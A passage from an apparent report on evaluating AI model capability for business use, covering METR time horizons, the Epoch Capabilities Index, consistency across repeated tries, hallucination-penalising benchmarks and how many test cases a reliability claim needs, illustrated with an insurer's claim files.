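The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because a doubling time depends only on ratios. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, and this year's models are still ahead of last year's by the same factor. The failed attempts matter because people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished.

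If the factor of 2.3 also applies to the November figure, the 27 hours could be anything from about 12 to 62. At the current pace, the figure grows by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so a forecaster's date would be off by that much, which is tolerable. But an employer could not tell from this estimate whether a model can take on two-day jobs now.

ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best engineers, which could change the doubling time too. If so, the times for those tasks are too short, the measured horizons of recent models are also too short, and the true pace is even faster. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

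None of this guarantees that the trend will continue. Moss fitted four reasonable statistical models to METR's data. They fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ widely.

### A forecast that could turn out wrong

On 14 January 2026 Cotra published a forecast of the longest 50% horizon any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the record would reach somewhat under 20 hours. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. She gave a 20% chance of a result below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40.

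Seven weeks later she took back that guess. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and she no longer found it plausible that, after ten more months, models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

As in Alexander's image bet, the terms were precise enough for her to see within weeks that she had expected too little, and roughly by how much. An organisation can set similarly precise expectations for the work it cares about, then use new releases to test its planning.

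November's 27 hours doesn't directly test the January forecast, because METR changed the tasks in between and the forecast was about the old ones. The result is close to the forecaster's first median and far below 100 hours. If time horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, they would have reached about 68 hours in nine months. One explanation for the gap is that the 12-hour estimate was too high. Its interval went down to 5.3 hours, which would have grown to 30. Another is that an hour of human work in the new tasks is harder for AI than an hour in the old ones. Running Opus 4.6 on the new tasks would test this. If it scores about 12 hours again, the scale has stayed the same.

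Cotra had partly seen this coming. She offered the 100 hours as what METR would find *if* it could measure that far, and she doubted that her colleagues could make suitable tasks. That leaves the March revision very hard to score, whatever happens by 31 December. A forecast of this type should name the exact tasks, or at least an older model that will take the new tasks as well. For the insurer it might read: *by June 2027, a 60% chance that some system gets 97% right on files that take an experienced clerk 30 to 60 minutes, tested on new files alongside the system we use today.*

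### Beyond software

The horizon measures software work and may not carry over to other fields. Nguyen and Fithian recount that METR tried the method on questions about videos in 2025 and found that the time people took had little to do with whether a model succeeded. METR has also charted horizons for other fields, and the trends look similar. In a reply on Transformer, the critic who wrote *Against the METR Graph* objects that many of those horizons rest on guesses about how long people take, not on timing them, and that the leading developers train hard for all of the tests involved. If he is right, the similarity between fields is weaker evidence than it looks.

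Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the largest study of ordinary work, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took 6,648 job tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue, wrote up to two concrete examples of each, and gave every example to five of 41 language models. People with experience in the job said how long the task takes and rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means a manager would accept it without edits. They collected more than 60,000 ratings.

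Over all models, 60% of answers reached a 7, and 27% reached a 9, meaning better than an average worker's. Length made surprisingly little difference. With t in minutes, the fitted line is

log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀(t)

so a task ten times as long costs only 0.27 in log-odds. From a starting point of 60%, success falls to about 53%. In the worked example at the start of this section, the same tenfold increase costs about 2.0, and success falls from 60% to 17%. Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern a crashing wave, because a small improvement in the model suddenly brings a whole range of longer tasks within reach. The flat one is a rising tide.

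The 50% horizon is a poor summary of a curve this flat. The curve crosses 50% at about 6,000 minutes (100 hours), but reaches only 73% at one minute. A company that read "100-hour horizon" and handed over its one-minute jobs would get bad answers to more than a quarter of them. If success rose by just under 7 points at every task length, the horizon would jump to 1,000 hours. This sensitivity explains the study's doubling time of 2.7 months for task length, which sounds faster than METR's 3.6 even though the underlying success rates rose by only 8 to 10 points a year.

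Some of the flatness may come from the method. Workers estimated the times instead of measuring them, and errors in the estimates make the curve look flatter than it is. GPT-4 had also filtered the tasks, keeping those where it predicted that a language model would save at least 10% of the time. The newest models date from the third quarter of 2025, so the success rates are out of date. These problems probably don't explain all of the flatness, because the difference between the slopes is so large.

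The slope also varies by occupation. In about half of the job families, longer tasks had clearly lower success rates, but in the rest the data showed no reliable effect of length. Legal work had the lowest average success rate, at 49.8%, and the written side of installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, at 69.0%. Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, while larger models outperformed smaller ones from the same period mainly on short tasks. A company with long tasks may therefore gain more from waiting for the next release than from paying for the biggest model today.

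Mertens and colleagues extend the trend to 2030 and project success rates of 88% to 97% for minimally sufficient work, depending on task length. They regard this as a fast scenario. Even then, success rates would only just reach the insurer's standard for letters that nobody reads.

Before the insurer grades its files by how long they take clerks, it should check that this time predicts how often a model succeeds. It can take a few hundred files that a model has already handled, group them by how long the clerks needed, and compare the model's success rates. If the model gets 96% of the ten-minute files right and 70% of the two-hour files, time is a good way to grade them. If the figures are 91% and 89%, the company would do better to grade files by how much comprehension or legal knowledge they require.

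### How well human time lasts as a standard

A file that takes a person forty minutes still takes forty minutes when a new model comes out, so human time meets the condition that a criterion should not refer to current models. The rating does need to describe the people, because a file that takes an experienced clerk forty minutes may take a new one two hours, and the horizon changes accordingly.

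Task length has no upper limit, but the supply of timed tasks is limited, as METR discovered with Opus 4.6. Paying skilled people to spend weeks on test tasks is expensive, a problem also covered in the section on showing what a model cannot do. Cotra also doubts that the measure is still meaningful for tasks that long. An engineer can't easily share out a one-hour bug among several colleagues, because each step depends on the one before, but a month's work usually splits into parts. She compares very long projects to a school test of a hundred questions, which is a hundred separate tasks of thirty seconds each. Similarly, 300 forty-minute claims would keep one clerk busy for five weeks, but a model that can handle one of them doesn't need a five-week horizon to handle them all. One of her colleagues has suggested using the calendar time that a large team would need, which would exclude time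 added only because one person does the parts in turn.

New tasks are easy to define, since anyone can time people doing them, but the move from 12 hours to 27 shows how hard it is to keep the scale the same when the tasks change. The next section describes an index that puts many tests on one scale, though its unit is less convenient than hours.

The published horizon is least useful to an employer on the last condition, that the measure should bear on a decision. Like an ADeLe score, it marks the point where a model succeeds 50% of the time, and it covers only software tasks. The insurer can still grade its own files by how long they take a clerk, as in the first section, but it should count real successes in each grade instead of estimating them from a curve.

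## Putting different tests on one scale

Suppose the insurer's model scored 80% on claim files collected in March, and a newer model scores 84% on files collected in June. To tell whether the change in score comes from the model or the files, the company can run the March model on the June files. If the March model scores 76%, the June files are harder, and the new model would probably have scored about 87% on the March files. If the provider has withdrawn the March model, the company can mix some March files into the June set instead.

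Published tests overlap in a similar way, because most models have scores on several of them. Epoch AI has collected scores on three sets of mathematics problems that differ widely in difficulty: GSM8K, OTIS Mock AIME (practice problems for a school competition) and FrontierMath.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 1% | – |
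| GPT-4.1 | – | 38% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | – | 87% | 25% |

Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common, but they can still be compared because GPT-4 took both the first and second tests, and GPT-4.1 took both the second and third. GSM8K therefore still helps measure how far GPT-5 is ahead of older models, although it is much too easy for GPT-5. GPT-4 is a weak link between the first two tests because it got nearly everything right on the first and nearly everything wrong on the second. Its scores show that the second test is much harder, but not how much harder. Measuring that difference requires tests of intermediate difficulty.

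### From single questions to whole tests

The statistics come from education, where *item response theory* lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The *discrimination*, a, is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. All of these numbers are unknown at the start, so a computer adjusts them together until the predicted answers match the real ones as closely as possible. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since a player's rating depends on the strength of the opponents, whose ratings depend on their own results.

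Developers often publish only a model's average score on a test, not its answers to each question. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore applied the equation to whole tests:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope, which is steep when the questions are all about equally hard. The curve has the same shape as those in ADeLe, but D comes from the models' results instead of a written rubric like ADeLe's.

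We can compare a test with difficulty D = 2.0 and slope α = 3 to a harder one with the same slope and D = 3.75.

| Capability | Test with D = 2.0 | Test with D = 3.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 23% | 0.2% |
| 2.65 | 88% | 4% |
| 3.5 | 98.9% | 32% |
| 4.0 | 99.8% | 68% |

The first two capabilities are Ho and colleagues' estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the easier test separates them well. It hardly separates models with capabilities of 3.5 and 4.0, because both score about 99% or more and a few faulty questions could hide the difference. The harder test easily separates those two models but is of little use for the older ones.

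The insurer's 87% comes from the same equation. In log-odds, the old model scored 0.23 lower on the June files than on the March files, and adding 0.23 to the new model's result raises it from 84% to 87%. This assumes that the two sets of files have the same slope.

### Why something has to stay fixed

The equation contains only the difference between C and D. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would therefore leave all the predicted scores the same, and so would doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. GPT-4's capability could be 1.60, 11.60 or 3.20, and the fit would be equally good.

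Ho and colleagues solved this by using WinoGrande, an old test of everyday reasoning, as the anchor. They set its difficulty to 0, which fixes the zero of the scale, and its slope to 1, which fixes the size of a unit. Using a different anchor made little difference to the results.

### What the first version found

The paper was a joint project of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind funded it. It used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It excluded models with three or fewer scores.

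The best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues checked the capability estimates against a measure outside the index, METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, meaning that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the log horizons. The median R² was 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison.

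With the horizon in minutes, the line is

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The paper gives two inconsistent doubling times for the horizon, around 5 months in the text and about 4 in a footnote. The footnote's figure follows from the formula. Growth of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, so the horizon doubles every 4.1 months. A doubling time of 5 months implies growth of 0.45 units a year, which is the bottom of the confidence interval.

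### The index in late 2026

Epoch AI publishes a continuing version, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it now anchors the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, rather than by using a test. For every other model, it estimates a range of plausible values and publishes the average with a 90% interval.

An index value means nothing by itself, but it can be converted back into expected test scores. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21.

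| Index | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A rise from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. A company that looked only at ARC-AGI would think progress had been much faster.

As of about September 2026, Epoch AI put the highest score at 162.5, for Claude Fable 5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored within 1.5 points of it, so the index can't rank the four. GPT-4 scored 126. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. When the index began, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, which is close to the figure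 in the paper's footnote.

Anthropic calculates its own version, which also includes internal tests. *Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Capabilities* reports scores of 162.0 for those two models and 160.7 for Claude Opus 5. Epoch AI's version puts Opus 5 at 161.6. The two versions use different tests, so their scores aren't comparable with each other.

### Models with unusual strengths

Rating models with a single number means assuming that a model better at one thing is better at everything. Ho and colleagues tested this by comparing each real score with the one the equation predicts. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. An organisation that works mostly with code or mostly with photographs would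 miss a relevant difference if it chose between the two families by the general index.

The single number still predicts most results fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Epoch AI has also added separate indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only the tests in that field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with 160 overall. But the calculation makes every field rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so these figures can't be used to tell whether mathematics is improving faster than software.

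Using more dimensions also requires more data. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single number with four and adds groups of people to the scale. Four of its ten runs settled on a different solution from the others. This shifted the dates when models would overtake the best human groups, in some cases by a few months and in others by years.

### Order and distance

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This claim is much harder to justify than the models' ranking, because the distances between scores depend on the curve the analyst chose.

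On the S-shaped curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on a test is as large a gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%. On a straight line, the first gain would be about three times the second. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with flat ends in place of the S-curve, and it fitted the data equally well. The choice of curve matters less when tests overlap, because a model near the top of one test is often in the middle of another. But the overlap can determine the distances between capability levels only if every test follows a curve of the same shape, and there is little reason to expect that of tests as different as school arithmetic and repairing software.

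Ho and colleagues also dropped random groups of benchmarks and repeated the calculation 100 times. The median growth was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as before, which is good evidence that no single benchmark determines the result. But all 100 runs used the same S-curve, so they would all share any distortion it causes.

Whether progress has sped up depends on these distances. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates a 90% acceleration starting in April 2024. Epoch AI's April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, found strong evidence of a speed-up in the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics tests, but none in WeirdML. The three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have explicitly targeted. If test-writers also shifted towards such problems after 2024, the scale may now favour what the new models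 do best. The lack of a speed-up in WeirdML is only weak evidence for this, because WeirdML has just a year of results from before reasoning models.

An employer can avoid most of the problem by treating a large gap as a sign that one model is generally stronger, without using the size of the gap in calculations. For example, a model that scores 150 is not 15% more capable than one that scores 130, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

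### Faults that come with the tests

Combining 38 tests doesn't remove the faults they share. If many of them have leaked into training data, the index will be too high for models that trained on them. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing tests on which a leading developer had published a score with tests on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about two and a half months of progress, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a developer can train towards a test without publishing its score. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models train towards tests more than others do. If so, the index would overestimate those models.

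The choice of tests also implicitly weights the index. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered them separately, it would count about twice, though no model had answered a new question. The collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so a high index is better evidence of skill in those areas than of skill at writing to customers.

Scores can also change after publication. An early table from Epoch AI lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a large reasoning budget at 142.5 points, while a later one lists the model at 146.9. The tables treat reasoning settings slightly differently, and the later one uses more results and a revised method. Still, a company that required 145 points would have rejected the model based on the first table and accepted it based on the second.

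### New tests that are too hard

A new test is hard to place on the scale until some models begin to pass it. Suppose a model with capability 2.5 scores 1%. The test's difficulty is about 4.0 if the slope is 3, but about 5.6 if the slope is 1.5. A second model that is half a unit better would score 4% in the first case and 2% in the second. On a test of 100 questions, the difference is two answers, which could easily be luck. Once a model scores 30% or 40%, the two possibilities are much easier to tell apart.

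Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. Forecasts of when models will master a hard test are therefore least reliable when the test has just come out.

Models can also become too good for the tests. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjustment for guessing. The index has no maximum, but it delays saturation only as long as people keep adding harder tests. A model that scored 95% on every existing test would be left out.

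### Choosing questions to suit the model

Most of the questions in a large test are too easy or too hard to help measure a particular model. *Adaptive testing* avoids asking them. Hofmann (2025), in *Fluid language model benchmarking*, describes a version developed at Ai2, a nonprofit AI research institute. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question from the answers of many earlier models.
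2. Give the new model a question of average difficulty and estimate its ability from the answer.
3. Choose the question that should add most to the precision of that estimate, then update the estimate.
4. Repeat until the model has answered a set number of questions.

The third step uses Fisher information. In the two-parameter formula, this is a² · p(1 − p), where a is the question's discrimination and p is the model's chance of answering correctly. It is largest when p is 50%. If questions have equal discrimination, one that the model has a 50% chance of getting right gives about as much information as 25 that it has a 99% chance of getting right.

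Hofmann and colleagues tried this on six benchmarks, using public results to estimate the questions' properties. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, their method needed a fiftieth of the questions, gave steadier scores than standard methods and better predicted results on other tests of the same ability. It also chose 99% fewer questions with wrong answer keys, probably because strong models lose points on such questions as often as weak ones do, which gives the questions low discrimination. The method also delayed saturation by moving to harder questions as a model improved.

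These results come from models partway through *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, rather than from finished commercial products. The method also needs a record of many models' answers to each question. The insurer has no such record for its claim files, but it could start by using the time a clerk takes on each file to estimate its difficulty. It would first give the model files that take a moderate amount of time, then move to longer ones if the model did well or shorter ones if it did badly.

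Adaptive testing quickly finds the grade of file where the model fails half the time. The insurer needs to know the grade where the model still gets 97% right. Those files are easier, so each result adds little information. Adaptive testing can show the insurer which grade to test, but the insurer will still have to check a lot of files at that grade.

### What a general index is good for

The index can help an organisation notice when models have changed substantially since it last tested them. The insurer might repeat its own tests whenever an available model scores 10 points more than the one it uses, which at the recent pace would happen about every eight or nine months. Ten points is well above both the uncertainty in most recent scores and the 4-point revision to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company should be more careful about claims that the pace itself has changed. In simulations, Ho and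 colleagues could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but on average their method also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration.

The index also helps with drawing up a shortlist. The small model GPT-5.4 Nano scored 146.3 in March 2026, about the same as o3, which had been the top model eleven months earlier. An insurer still using o3 would have had good reason to try Nano. The index leaves out price and speed, so the company has to compare those itself. It should also consider specialised models, which may score low overall but be excellent at one job.

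No index value can justify approving a task. The tests behind the index include none of the insurer's claims, and the harness may differ from the one the company uses. The index also doesn't meet the first condition for a stable criterion, because the gap between two particular models defines its unit.

The insurer can, however, add its own files to the scale. If it tests six or eight models with known index values on them, it can fit a difficulty and a slope for its own work and predict how a new model will do. If the curve predicts 95% for a new release but the model scores 88% on the files, the insurer should act on the 88% and look for what makes its claims harder for this model than its general score suggests.

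## Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If a new release gets 88% of the insurer's claim files right on one run, the company can't tell whether the same 12% would go wrong on a second run. The model may never get those files right, or it may make errors at random on any file. The company needs different checks for each case, even though the average is the same.

Let p be the chance that a system gets a given file right on one try, and suppose it tries the file k times. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next, then

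P(right at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

P(right every time) = pᵏ

| One try | At least once in five | All five |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 97% | almost 100% | 86% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 95% |

Success at least once is the right measure when someone can pick out the good result. A programmer can run five versions of a program through its tests and keep the one that passes, so the failures cost only money. In Alexander's image bet, too, one good picture in ten was enough. But if the insurer sends letters without anyone reading them, nobody can pick out the good ones, so the system has to be right every time. METR's 50% and 80% time horizons refer to success rates on single tries.

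### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models both average 90% on a set of questions. One is *erratic* and has a 90% chance of getting each question right, while the other is *patchy* and is always right on the same 90% of the questions and always wrong on the rest.

| | One try | At least once in five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic model | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| Patchy model | 90% | 90% | 90% |

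An evaluator can't distinguish the two models from a single run of the test. Putting the 90% average into pᵏ gives 59% for both, which is wrong for the patchy one. The formula applies to one question at a time, so the evaluator has to repeat each question, apply the formula to it, and then average the results.

The patchy model is easier to supervise if someone can recognise the files it gets wrong. If it always fails on handwritten invoices, the company can send those to a clerk and post the other letters unread. The failures recur, so a clerk who studies them has a good chance of finding the pattern. The erratic model might get any letter wrong, so a clerk has to read them all.

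But repetition exposes the erratic model's mistakes. If the company asks it five times which policy clause applies and takes the majority answer, it will be right 99.1% of the time. On the files the patchy model gets wrong, it gives the same wrong answer all five times, and a manager could easily mistake that agreement for accuracy. The patchy model is therefore more dangerous if nobody can say in advance which tenth of the files it fails on.

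Real models fall somewhere in between. On METR's software tasks they were closer to patchy, because a model's repeated runs at a task usually all succeeded or all failed.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on questions that are easy for people. The test, from Google, has 544 questions in 20 categories, such as counting objects, sorting lists and reading charts. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the names, order or picture but require the same skill.

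The writers wanted originals that were simple to explain, solvable by people using common sense, and absurd for a leading model to fail. Four people tried each one with only pen and paper. Kelly and colleagues kept an original only if at least three of the four got it right, then removed families with ambiguous questions or faulty answers. On the surviving originals, people were right 90.8% of the time.

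People sometimes get these "easy for people" questions wrong. Twelve of the 18 models beat the human score of 90.8% on a single try, although the models also answered the variants and the people did not. No person answered the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure for consistency.

Each model answered every question six times, without tools. Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four tries picked at random from those six would all be right. If a model got five of the six right, there are 15 ways to pick four tries, and five of them leave out the failure, so the score is 5/15, or about 33%. Raising the success rate of 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but with so few tries, that method overestimates on average. Multiplying the scores of the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 tries succeed.

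| Model | One try | At least once in four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they got all 16 tries right in only 86% of families. In the other 14%, they got at least one of the 16 tries wrong, so 14% is not the share of answers that were wrong.

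GPT-6.2 Astra is almost purely patchy. Its first three scores are almost equal, so it gets nearly every question either right every time or wrong every time. If its errors fell at random, only about 70% of families would be free of errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much more erratic. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family scores came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

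About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most often a misjudged position or direction (31%) or a miscount (23%). An AI judge sorted the errors, and a second judge from another company put the visual share at 72%. The share is high partly because 58% of the questions include an image, but the models also did worse on images. The nine highest-ranked models scored 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on those with images.

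More reasoning hardly helped with images. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its family score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. An insurer that pays for more reasoning should therefore expect more accurate arithmetic, but little improvement in counting the cracked tiles in a photograph. People showed the opposite pattern, doing best on images and worst on logic and arithmetic, so a clerk's sense of which files are easy may be a poor guide to which ones the model will get right.

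### Ceilings, floors and the choice of questions

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the hardest things a model can do and hide which simple things it does right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 tries must succeed. Kelly and colleagues say the gap should be expected to widen because small error rates compound, as in the earlier example of ten easy sums.

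They also conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability, because the models solved nearly every family at least once. This is less convincing, because a model that always fails one of a family's four questions and always passes the other three still counts as having solved the family, though it may be unable to answer that one question. The results do show that the failures are narrow. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions.

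The choice of questions affects the absolute scores a good deal. The exam includes an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and a variant only if at least one of seven models got it wrong. Suppose that only one easy question in twenty would pass this filter, and that models always get the others right. A model that fails 3% of tries on the exam would then fail only 0.15% of tries on easy questions in general, and the gap between its scores for one try and for sixteen would be much smaller.

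Comparisons between models are more reliable, because 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished. But new models may share weaknesses with older ones from the same developer, and six of the seven models used to choose the questions came from Google and Anthropic. This may have helped OpenAI's models, which took three of the top four places.

The exam's questions fail the first condition for a stable criterion because the writers chose them based on what mid-2026 models got wrong. But the scoring rule doesn't depend on any model, so the insurer could take fifty of its own files, write three variants of each, and count how many families a system gets right every time.

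### Admitting ignorance

A refusal counts as a failure in the exam, just like a wrong answer. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points. The insurer would treat refusals and wrong answers differently, because a refused file takes some of a clerk's time, while a wrong letter may reach a customer.

Accuracy scores hide this difference. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its 2025 models on a test of factual questions.

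| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If a test gives no credit for "I don't know", guessing can only raise a model's score.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its first version, with 6,000 difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and business. The model has no documents or search tools, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Two of the resulting measures are

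hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra's rate at 59%. Of the questions it did not get right, the model gave a wrong answer to 59% and a partial answer or none to the rest. The rate is therefore different from the share of all its answers that were false.

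The share of *all* questions that a model gets wrong can be quite different. The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) with those for Claude Fable 5.2 from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the version released in October. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
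|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it knows more.

Whether Fable or Gemini 4 Carbon is better depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose the insurer's questions produced results in the same proportions, and each unanswered question cost $20 of a clerk's time. Out of 100 questions, Fable would get 12 wrong and leave 9 unanswered, while Carbon would get 5 wrong and leave 37 unanswered (counting partial answers as unanswered). Fable would be cheaper if a wrong answer cost less than $80, and Carbon if it cost more. The net score's fixed penalty for wrong answers may not suit a particular business.

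A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, one of the lowest on the list. A model that never answered would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0, and Jackson and colleagues say that score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. The insurer should therefore set both a minimum share of sent letters that are right and a maximum share of files that the system may hand back.

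The tendency to guess can also change suddenly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate on the older version of the test had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

AA-Omniscience tests what models remember, whereas the insurer's harness gives the model the policy. The company could still test for guessing by removing a page or a date from some of its files, so that the model should refer the claim to a colleague. Guessing does less harm in other work. Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that attempts that might fail are useful when writing software, where a programmer can test the result.

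### How much testing a reliability claim needs

Suppose a system gets 60 files right in a row. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of n successes without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A system with failure rate q passes all n trials with probability (1 − q)^n, which is close to e^(−qn) for small q and drops below 5% once q exceeds about 3/n. So 60 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most 5%, 300 support 1%, and 3,000 support 0.1%.

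Showing that a system meets the insurer's 97% standard takes about 100 files without a mistake. But this test would reject many good systems. A system that fails only 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing. A larger sample that allows a few failures is fairer and gives the same confidence.

| Failures allowed | Files needed to show a failure rate below 3% | Chance that a system with a 1% failure rate passes |
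|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 37% |
| 1 | 160 | 52% |
| 2 | 210 | 65% |

In the insurer's first test, 194 of 200 files were right, a score of 97%. But with six failures in 200, the true failure rate could be nearly 6%, so the test supports claiming a success rate of only about 94%.

To test at this level, a clerk has to spend five weeks working out the right answers for 300 files, at forty minutes each. The company can reuse the answers for the next model, as long as the policy wording hasn't changed and the files haven't leaked. Showing a 0.1% failure rate would take one clerk about a year.

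### Trials that fail together

The 3/n rule counts *independent* trials. If the insurer runs 60 files five times each, it has 300 results but may have much less evidence than 300 separate files would give. For a perfectly patchy model, the extra 240 runs add nothing. A common approximation for N files with m tries each is

effective number of trials ≈ N · m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between tries on the same file, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 100 trials. The formula is meant for the precision of averages, so with the 3/n rule it gives only a rough guide.

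Testing variants of a task may be more informative than repeating the same task. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the correlation between questions in the same family was only 0.09 to 0.20 for the top 12 models. If the insurer's files behaved similarly, 75 files with three variants each would count as roughly 190 to 240 independent trials.

A model can also fail on many separate files for the same reason. If a hundred claims come from one flood, many may include invoices from the same builder. A model that misreads that builder's layout will get many of those claims wrong, and a test without such invoices won't reveal the problem. A sample spread over several months and regions gives more independent evidence than the same number of files from one week.

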